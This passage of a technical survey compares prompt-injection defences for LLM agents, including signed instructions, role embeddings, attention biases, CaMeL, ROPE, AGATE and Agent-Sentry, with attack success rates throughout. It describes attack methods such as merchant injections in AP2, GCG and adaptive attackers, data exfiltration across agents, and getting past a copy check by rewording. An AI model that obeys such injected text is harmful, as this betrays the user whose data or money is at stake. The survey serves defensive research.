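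But Peh's design allows the gateway to remove the signatures after verifying everything and before calling the model. The model then receives the same string as it would from an application that had added the labels without any cryptography. Its next token depends only on that string, so the stranger's email has the same chance of influencing it. If the gateway leaves the signatures in, the model receives extra characters that it can't verify. Either way, the signature establishes which key holder produced the text, but we need separate evidence that the model gives signed text more weight. The research on role confusion gives reason to doubt this, because the style of a text may outweigh a trust label just as it may outweigh other labels.

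Signatures protect the labels on text that passes through databases or other organisations before it reaches the prompt. Without them, someone with access to a shared store could edit a trusted instruction, and the model could not detect the change.

A signature can do more where outsiders have no legitimate reason to write. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a system already in use, in which Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude produces. When an application sends a block back, Anthropic's servers check that Claude wrote it, so a forged block should fail. But a web page that imitates Claude's reasoning arrives as tool output, where this check doesn't apply.

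### Refusing what nobody signed

A gateway that refuses every unsigned instruction can protect an application that accepts commands only from known people, without relying on the model's judgement. But a mailbox assistant has to read mail from strangers, and a research assistant has to read web pages. If the gateway refuses all unsigned text, these agents can't do their jobs. If it admits the text with an "untrusted" label, protection depends on how the model treats that label. Admitting the harmless sentences and refusing only the instructions would require something to interpret the text first.

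Weng and colleagues propose a system that lets the agent read anything but refuses actions that nobody signed for. A member of staff signs a list of steps in advance. Each step names a tool and limits its inputs, for example to a particular payee and amount. Software releases one step at a time and blocks any tool call that doesn't match that step.

In 85 cases where an injection tried to change the details of a financial transaction, it succeeded 51.8% of the time with DeepSeek-Chat and 100% with GPT-4o-mini. With the signed steps, the success rate was zero for both. An attacker can still influence what the model writes. On AgentDojo, 8.3% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini still counted as successful, all because the model mentioned a hotel the attacker wanted it to mention.

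Someone must know the steps before the agent starts in order to sign for them. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants, for this reason. An owner who asks for a summary of her mail could sign for reading mail and nothing else, but if she asks her assistant to deal with whatever has come in, she can't sign for steps that depend on messages she hasn't read.

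Shopping agents have this difficulty too. In the payment protocol AP2, the user signs what she wants, the merchant signs the cart, and her wallet signs the payment. AP2's security document states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and the protocol relies on limits in the signed documents, such as a maximum price, to contain the damage. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves those limits empty.

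Researchers tested three attacks that a dishonest merchant could make through product descriptions, using the Gemini Flash-Lite line of models that AP2's sample agents use by default. In the first, the agent fetched another customer's payment details in 90% of attempts. This happens before a cart exists, so no signed document covers it. In the second, the agent created a validly signed cart that didn't match what the user had been shown in 56% of attempts. In the third, the description contained no instruction, only a factual claim about the stock or the product's lineage. The agent switched to a more expensive item 73.3% of the time, and every signature on the purchase was valid. One model from another company did so only 1.2% of the time, so models can learn to resist this attack, but a buyer has no way to verify that a given model has.

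Louck and colleagues propose tying each request for payment details to the user's session and each item in the cart to the listing the user saw. These checks blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase. In the third, the cart matches the listing, so their system can only flag spending the user hasn't authorised and ask her to confirm it.

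## Can origin be built into the model itself?

A gateway can verify who signed an email, but the model still receives the email as text. Several research groups have therefore modified models to also receive a label that only the application can set. This approach grew out of earlier work on training models to respect markers in the prompt.

### Markers that nobody else can type

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a flaw in early payphones. The telephone network signalled the end of a call with a 2,600 Hz tone, sent over the same line as the voices. A caller who played that tone into the handset, for example with a toy whistle from a cereal box, could make free calls. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by separating the signals from the voices.

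StruQ similarly gives an application separate inputs for instructions and data. A program joins them with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that would produce one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because deleting one reserved token could join the text on either side into another.

The model then has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues left half of their training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to the data of every example that had any data, and the correct answer always ignored that instruction. After this training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on either of two models with 7 billion parameters. But GCG, an automated search that uses a model's internal numbers to find an effective string of tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

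StruQ trains a model only towards the right answer. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign also train the model away from the answer that follows the injected instruction.

Adaptive attacks defeated both approaches. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacking model that learned by trial and error defeated StruQ in every case tested. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with an adaptive search. The attacking model succeeded mostly by imitating system text, as we would expect if models infer a text's role from its style.

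The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks isn't always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences on the small model Qwen3-4B. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

### A label on every token

A reserved marker shows where the data begins, but the tokens after it are not themselves marked. Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The word "invoice" has the same embedding in the owner's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from context who wrote it.

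*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented when instructions and data share embeddings and nothing else enforces a separation between them. The proof doesn't show that an enforced separation would be enough to prevent it.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), or ISE, gives each role its own list of numbers, which the model learns in training and adds to the embedding of every token in that role. The application chooses the role, so the stranger can't change it by rewording the email.

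*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation is fixed and adds no learned parameters, but the model needs further training to use it.

ASIDE was tested on six models, none of which was trained on attacks. On one set of injections hidden in text, the attacks' average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another, it fell only from 45% to 36%. With both ASIDE and ISE, a linear probe could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the start. In later layers, the probe's accuracy with ISE dropped to about what it was in an ordinary model, while with ASIDE it stayed higher.

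Zverev and colleagues also gave injected text the embeddings meant for instructions and changed nothing else. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often, so the rotation itself provides some of the protection.

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a label added only at the input loses its effect in later layers. They therefore add a label at every layer:

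x′ = x + s_j(k)

Here x is the token's list of numbers on entering layer j, and s_j(k) is the list that layer j has learned for privilege level k. They compared three ways of supplying the label, using SecAlign's style of training. GCG tried to make each model print a fixed word, and succeeded this often:

| Model | Reserved markers | Label at the input (ISE) | Label at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
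| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

All three methods stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks, so only the optimised attack distinguished them. Kariyappa and Suh tested only single exchanges and offer no formal guarantee.

A separate label can't be forged, but a model may still underweight it and judge origin by style, as models often do with role labels. A researcher who helped develop role probes said that changes of this general kind brought only small gains over baselines in some early trials.

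### Limiting what the model attends to

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, use the label to restrict how much one part of the context can influence another. They call the result a Provenance-Aware Transformer, after the transformer, the design behind most language models. The application assigns every token to one of four classes, called rings:

| Ring | Contents |
|---|---|
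| 0 | the operator's system prompt |
| 1 | the assistant's own earlier output |
| 2 | the user's input and other permitted content |
| 3 | untrusted external content |

The first change resembles ISE. The model adds a learned origin embedding to the embedding of each token:

x_i = E_tok(t_i) + α · E_org(r_i)

Here t_i is the token at position i, r_i is its ring, and α is a scale that starts at 0.1 and changes during training. The scale is needed because the next step, normalisation, rescales the sum to a standard size. Suppose the origin part has size 1 and the token part has size 10 (invented numbers). If training increases the token part to 50, normalisation leaves the origin part with a much smaller share. Training can offset this by increasing α.

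The second change affects attention, the step in which a model decides how much each earlier token contributes to the one it is processing. For a token at position i, the model gives every available position j a score. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which produces weights that add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues add a bias to the score:

a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + b(r_i, r_j)

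The first term is the usual score, computed from two lists of numbers, q_i and k_j, of length d. The bias b depends only on the two rings. It starts at zero for most pairs, but starts strongly negative when the assistant's tokens or the user's tokens (ring 2) attend to ring 3. Without the negative bias for ring 2, a stranger's instruction could reach the assistant's tokens through the user's. Training then adjusts the bias values, which are the same in every layer.

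To see the effect, suppose the assistant is choosing its next word and can attend to only three items. All the numbers here are invented, including a bias of −8 for the email:

| Item | Score | Weight | Score with bias | Weight with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | 2 | 24% | 2 | 73% |
| The assistant's notes | 1 | 9% | 1 | 27% |
| The stranger's email | 3 | 67% | −5 | 0.07% |

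The email had the most influence before the bias was applied and has almost none afterwards. But its weight isn't zero, and if its original score had been 11 instead of 3, its weight would still be 67% after the bias. Zhang and colleagues call the bias an architectural guarantee, which is too strong because the bias is finite and training can change it. An infinitely negative bias would block the email completely, but then the assistant couldn't summarise it.

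### Training and test results

Zhang and colleagues adapted four existing models in two stages. The first used 105,000 labelled examples of conversation, academic questions, mathematics and programming to train the models to work with the new parts. This stage also pushed the origin embeddings for the system prompt and the user in different directions and made the system prompt's embedding larger.

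The second stage trained the models to ignore ring 3. It used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained an injection. Each injection was an instruction to output a particular string that would appear in the answer only if the model followed it.

They then used four test sets. One consisted of 4,375 examples held back from the same collection as the training data. The others were PI-Attack (8,256 classification examples), DataSentinel (178 classification examples) and Math-Tutor (3,800 mathematics problems). For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rates were:

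| Version | Held-back examples | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.50% | 21.30% | 24.14% | 17.22% |
| Further training without the new parts | 0.80% | 2.32% | 8.62% | 0.33% |
| Full design | 0.69% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |

On familiar attacks, training alone did almost as well as the full design. The new parts helped more on unfamiliar ones, especially with Mistral-7B, where the attack success rate on PI-Attack was 17.77% without them and 0.03% with them. The zero for DataSentinel appears to come from only 58 injections, judging by the percentages, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

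Most of the protection came from the bias. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the trained Llama model and kept the origin embeddings, attacks succeeded 68 to 90% of the time, far more often than against the original model. The bias had probably hidden the injections so well during training that the model never learned another way to resist them.

An AI judge compared the models' answers to 805 general requests with those of the original models, to check whether the models were still useful. A score of 50% means equal quality. The full design scored 49.5% on the smallest model, 48.8% on Llama, 60.9% on Qwen and 42.7% on Mistral. Without the first training stage, the scores fell to between 18% and 29%, though the protection hardly changed.

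The last tests used white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read all the model's internal numbers. On Llama, the GCG attack succeeded 50.71% of the time against the original model, 3.19% after training alone and 1.44% against the full design. A second attack, Neural Exec, succeeded 48.44%, 19.69% and 1.56% of the time, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues call these attacks adaptive because the search runs against the protected model itself, but both methods come from earlier work. *The Attacker Moves Second* criticises researchers who apply general methods such as GCG without redesigning them for the defence. It considers gradient-based methods like GCG still unreliable and recommends attacks that work directly on text, including attacks by people. On a selected set of tasks, its automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers together succeeded every time. A defence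 that survives such testing could still be broken later.

### What the labels gave away

The way Zhang and colleagues labelled their training examples raises a more serious doubt. They placed each injection inside a document, assigning only the injected words to ring 3 and the rest of the document to ring 2, with the user's own words. The label therefore identified the attack, so the model could ignore everything in ring 3 and still use the document to answer.

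A mailbox assistant's application can't do this, because it can identify an email as coming from outside but can't identify which sentence in it is an injection. If it could, it could delete that sentence. Instead, it would have to put the whole email in ring 3, and the bias would then suppress the parts the owner wants summarised.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses useful ring 3 text as strongly as it suppresses an injection. They suggest separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents, or milder suppression combined with a detector. Their test of usefulness used general requests, so it doesn't show how well a model answers questions about a document entirely in ring 3. The comparison with ordinary training is also uneven, because only the full design received the labels.

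### A separate gate for each attention head

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to let a model read outside text without obeying it. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which run in parallel and tend to specialise, for example in copying text or following instructions. A head that follows instructions could therefore ignore an email while other heads read it.

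Their application labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. For each pair of labels, every head learns a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the attention weight before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. This is the same as adding a bias to the score, except that each head has its own values. Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more. Shilov and colleagues also tried suppressing untrusted text equally in all heads, and concluded that the variation between heads matters.

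They tested the gates on whole tool results, without marking which words were the injection. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the share of tasks the model completed under attack rose from 36.2% to 52.4%. But on AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks, the share it completed without an attack fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. ASIDE did much worse with tools. When Shilov and colleagues adapted it to gpt-oss-20b, the model completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks.

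They also trained models to write injections against particular targets. The best of these attackers had the following success rates:

| Target | No defence | SecAlign's training | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The strongest attacks on the gated models came from attackers trained against SecAlign. An attacker trained against the gates had few successes to learn from, so the low success rates may partly reflect a poorly trained attacker.

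Shilov and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol refine a white-box attack over 50 rounds, specifically to defeat the gates. The resulting attack needed about three times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate as it did against the same model without gates. A determined attacker may have that much computing available. The researchers conclude that no finite set of tests can establish that a defence is secure.

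Shilov and colleagues also ran the role-probe check that Ye and colleagues proposed. With the gates, the probes identified tool output more accurately and gave injected text a lower user score. This suggests that the gates did more than teach the model to recognise particular attacks.

However, the model became less likely to warn the user. In a test with emails, gpt-oss-20b reported 11.03% of injections without the gates and 3.11% with them. When Shilov and colleagues left on only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, the model reported 28.2%.

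### What the application has to know

All these designs depend on the application to label text correctly. An application that inserts a summary as a user message, as Claude Code and Codex did in the compaction tests, would also give the summary the user's ring. The model would then treat any stranger's words in the summary as the user's, even if it followed the labels reliably.

One document may also have several authors. An email can quote an earlier message from the owner, and a shopping page can contain the shop's text and its customers' reviews. The labels apply to individual tokens, so an application can label each part of a page differently if it knows who wrote it. In one website test, Shilov and colleagues labelled content written by visitors as untrusted and the fixed parts of the page as trusted. This is harder with an ordinary document, where nothing may show who wrote which sentence.

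The rings also combine origin with authority. Ring 2 contains both the user's requests and any document the application permits, and ring 3 contains text from every stranger. The model therefore doesn't receive the name of a principal, and an instruction in a permitted document has the same label as one from the user.

A label can also be lost when the model copies text. If the assistant quotes a stranger's sentence in its notes, the copy belongs to ring 1 because the assistant wrote it, so the bias no longer suppresses it. Shilov and colleagues also usually treat the model's own output as trusted.

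Even with correct labels, the model needs to know what the user has authorised. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, which may require an agent to follow instructions from an outside source. They therefore regard their gates as one part of a larger defence, which needs another way to decide which sources to trust and which instructions the user has approved.

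## Can the software around the model tie each action to its origin?

Even with a label inside the model, how far the model follows an email still depends on the model itself. The application can instead treat everything the model writes as possibly influenced by outside text, and check each tool call before carrying it out. To do this, it keeps provenance records, which show where a text or value came from.

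If the owner of the mailbox wants only a summary, a ban on sending mail is enough. But suppose she asks, "Send this month's invoice to my accountant, at the address in her latest email." The agent then has to send mail, and it has to get the address from the same mailbox that contains the stranger's email.

### Planning before reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a leading system of this kind, in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs code step by step. For the accountant request, the steps would be:

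1. A privileged model reads the owner's request and nothing from the mailbox. It writes a plan as a short program: find the accountant's latest email, extract the address, fetch the invoice and send it to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. The privileged model never sees the emails.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which can return a value but can't call a tool.
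4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the values and their records and allows or refuses the call. Developers write the policies beforehand.

When the owner asks only for a summary, the plan contains no step that sends mail, and the stranger's order can't add one. Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023. But the division doesn't protect the values the plan uses. If the search returns an email from someone posing as the accountant, the quarantined model may extract the wrong address, and a correct plan then sends the invoice to the stranger. The policies are meant to catch this. One might block sending private data to anyone not recorded as allowed to read it.

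*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measures how much each part contributes by pairing each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would normally never contain, so planning first is generally enough to stop it. Whether the other 47 succeed depends on what happens to the values.

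### What the protection costs

No attack succeeded against the full version of CaMeL in any of the AgentDojo results below, but CaMeL left many ordinary tasks unfinished. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) quote CaMeL's published results because they couldn't fully reproduce them. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports an adapted run of CaMeL's released code.

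| Reported by | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Completed in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo banking, two newer models | 37.5% | 67% and 71% with CaMeL's policies off |

The last row suggests that most of the loss comes from the policies. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs on each model with the policies on, compared with 32 on one model and 34 on the other with them off.

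### Where the records go wrong

A provenance record is useful only if it follows the value everywhere. Garby and colleagues found places in CaMeL's interpreter where it doesn't. When a plan inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the interpreter treated the value as trusted.

They also found a subtler leak of secrets. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the second step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the flag as secret. The program can then send the flag to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is high.

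Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove that the language's labels follow every value. Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL without its policies. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The agent relies partly on letting the planning model "endorse" some untrusted data, which means declaring that a sensitive tool may use it. The model has to do this before it reads any outside text, but an endorsement can still let an attacker's value through.

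Records of origin can also be lost between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the data from a database, which also contained an attacker's instruction. The coordinating agent had the data summarised and included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

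The repair sends the instruction and the data separately, so the receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the repair. Agents completed fewer tasks with the repair, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

### Sources that the owner names

CaMeL has to plan before reading the emails. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the model read everything and choose its own steps, then checks the values the model puts into sensitive tool calls. Developers first list every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with the parameters an attacker could exploit, such as a recipient's address. Each parameter gets a default rule about where its value may come from.

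For the accountant request, ROPE would work like this:

1. A language model called the router reads the owner's request and some facts about her account, but no emails. It identifies the accountant as a source the owner has named, and allows the recipient's address to come from the accountant's emails.
2. The assistant reads the mailbox. As each email arrives, a program called the origin labeler looks up the sender's identity as the mail platform verified it. It puts the accountant's email among the trusted texts and leaves the stranger's out.
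3. The assistant proposes to send the invoice to an address. A checking program, with no language model in it, allows this only if the address occurs whole in a trusted text.

The labeler never reads an email's content, so the stranger gains nothing by signing an email with the accountant's name. It also labels each email only once, so nothing the assistant later writes or concludes can move the stranger's email into the trusted set.

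At step t, the checking program admits the values

Adm_t = { v : v occurs whole in some c in C_t }

where C_t is the set of trusted texts the assistant has received so far. A value v occurs whole in a text c if the characters just before and after it aren't letters, digits or any of . _ @ + - and the colon. Suppose the accountant's email gives the invented address anna@ledger.example:

| Address the assistant proposes | Result | Reason |
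|---|---|---|
| anna@ledger.example | allowed | it occurs whole in her email |
| na@ledger.example | refused | in her email, another letter comes just before it |
| anna@ledger.example.net | refused | her email doesn't contain it |

(Taken literally, the rule also refuses the genuine address if its only appearance is at the end of a sentence, with a full stop right after it.)

This check is exact, like Alice's check for her name in the text Bob signed. Ma and colleagues prove that the decision about a given address stays the same however persuasively the stranger rewrites the email. They also prove that no value found only in text an attacker could write can reach a parameter that ROPE guards by origin.

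The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly and that the developers' list includes every harmful parameter. ROPE also trusts some of the user's own records, such as a log of past payments, so untrusted values must be kept out of them. Otherwise the assistant could copy a stranger's account number into a record and later read it back as trusted. ROPE prevents this if every value written to such a record has passed a check at least as strict as the one for its later use.

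### How ROPE performed

Ma and colleagues used AgentDyn, whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks without attacks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed no tasks. With DRIFT, which plans from the request but can revise the plan, it completed 18.3%.

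In another test, an automated attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds against each defence. ROPE was hardly affected, but the success rate against DRIFT on one model rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. Six rounds is a short search, and the test didn't include human testers, who broke many earlier defences.

A model's mistakes matter most in ROPE's router. In the main tests, the router was Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened the default rules in only two places across 60 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash loosened them in 67 places, and attacks then succeeded 5.8% of the time. Developers can forbid the router to loosen any default. This stopped every attack in the test, even with weak routers, but with those routers the agent completed only 15 to 18% of tasks.

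### Permission for the action and permission for the data

ROPE can establish that an address came from the accountant, but not that the owner wanted this particular invoice sent there. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separately checks whether anyone authorised the action and whether the data in it may go to that destination.

In one example, an agent reads a maintenance guide with an instruction to copy a "deployment check" value, which is really a password, from a file into a public internet record. The agent may be entitled to read the file and update the record, but that doesn't entitle it to publish what the file contains.

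In AGATE, an approval applies to one session and to the exact arguments of a tool call, so a different recipient requires a new approval. By default, approvals expire after 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE also keeps a separate log, which it uses to ask again if the agent repeats an action on the same target. Together, these measures come close to agreement as restated for agents, including its protection against replays. A sentence claiming that the user approved something can't grant permission, which must come from the operator's settings or a real approval event in the application.

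Operators can also approve a tool more broadly in advance, and then protection depends mostly on the check on the data. AGATE keeps fingerprints of 12-character stretches of the text the agent reads, and looks for them in what the agent tries to send or write.

Rewording defeated this check in one test, which used a simulated deletion tool. A file falsely claimed that the user had given standing permission to delete mail permanently. AGATE refused the agent's first attempt because of copied material, but allowed the request after the agent rewrote the arguments. AGATE also refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight refusals blocked legitimate reuse of text, and two came from mistaken matches on file names. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how many of the tasks failed as a result.

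ROPE and AGATE both look for matching text, but they make opposite errors. ROPE allows a value only if it finds a match in trusted text, so it rejects a correct value that the model has reworded or calculated. AGATE blocks actions that match registered text, so rewording lets a harmful action through. CaMeL tries to avoid the problem by tracking values through each calculation, so the gaps in its interpreter matter.

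### When the model reports its own sources

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model to label the origin of each value. It adds fields to every tool call, and the model fills in the value's source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Software compares the resulting pattern with earlier runs and allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear. Unclear calls are checked against a list of known values and then, if necessary, by a second language model that judges whether the call fits the user's request.

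One of their examples shows why the source matters. In some office tasks, the user wants to email a colleague called Lily. In another, the user wants to delete a calendar event, but an injected instruction tells the agent to email Lily. A list of approved addresses either lets the attack through or blocks the genuine emails. Agent-Sentry can tell the cases apart because in the attack, Lily's address came from a tool result and the user never asked to email anyone.

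However, a model that has mistaken a stranger's sentence for the owner's may also report the owner as the sentence's source. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these reports aren't always reliable. When the model reports copying a value from a trusted source, their software checks whether the value is in that source and whether it also appears in untrusted text. These checks work best for copied values, because a value that the model reports deriving may not appear in either place.

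On a large set of runs that Sequeira and colleagues generated themselves, the main version of Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. On runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it allowed 69.1% and blocked 91.2%. The paper also reports 95.1% and 94.3% on those runs, but for a version fitted to the same runs on which it was tested. All of these tests replayed recorded runs, so an attacker couldn't react to the defence. Agent-Sentry takes about 4 seconds per run, compared with 27 for CaMeL.

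Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, give the model's account less influence. Their software compares it with facts held on a server, such as the user's request and the outside documents in use. If the account contradicts those facts or omits an untrusted document, the software refuses the action. A matching account never adds permissions. The software refused the action in all 96 test cases with contradictions, but Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves, so this mainly shows that the software follows its rules.

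*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system in which a separate model records any action or value that an email suggests, and the record remains for the rest of the task. A stranger's address therefore stays untrusted when it reappears in the assistant's notes, whereas with labels inside the model, copying the address could make it seem trustworthy. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in the four main tests. The system still depends on models to recognise suggested actions and to judge whether the user authorised them.

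| System | Who records the origin of a value | What a model could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | the interpreter | the plan, or the value it extracts from a text |
| ROPE | the labeler, from identities the platform verified | which sources the owner named |
| AGATE | software that registers what the agent reads | nothing in the decision itself, which uses no model |
| Agent-Sentry | the model that runs the agent | the source, or the final judgement in unclear cases |

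### Tasks that depend on a stranger's text

Some tasks require the agent to take a value from unauthenticated text. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to fetch her electricity bill from a website and pay it following the instructions on the bill. The account number appears only in the bill. ROPE blocks the payment because a forged number would have the same origin as the real one. Across all the tests without attacks, 215 of 411 tasks failed. ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of those failures, and in 83 of the 96, the value came only from text that an attacker could have written.

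Allowing such values can also let attacks succeed. The only two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent involved a request to make the payment described in a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. CaMeL is not designed to prevent this kind of attack. A signed bill would help, since ROPE could then treat the electricity company as a source the user had named.

Planning first can also fail on these tasks. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out several kinds of instruction, whatever the file contained. The program never changed, but with the policies off, it did what the attacker wanted.

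A message may do harm even when it goes to the right recipient. In one test, a user asked for a summary of an article to be sent to Alice, and the article contained an instruction to send her a suspicious link. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named Alice and because ROPE can't check the origin of free text that the model is supposed to compose. Cases like this made up 21 of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in the standard tests.

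In another 23, the agent made no harmful tool call but recommended a hotel to the user because injected text had promoted it. Sequeira and colleagues also exclude misleading answers from what Agent-Sentry tries to prevent. In CaMeL, an email can mislead the quarantined model that summarises it, and the summary still reaches the user.

A wrong answer can lead to a wrong action later. Suppose the stranger can't get the invoice forwarded but does get a false new address for the accountant into the summary. If the owner believes the summary and types that address into her next request, ROPE will accept the address as hers.
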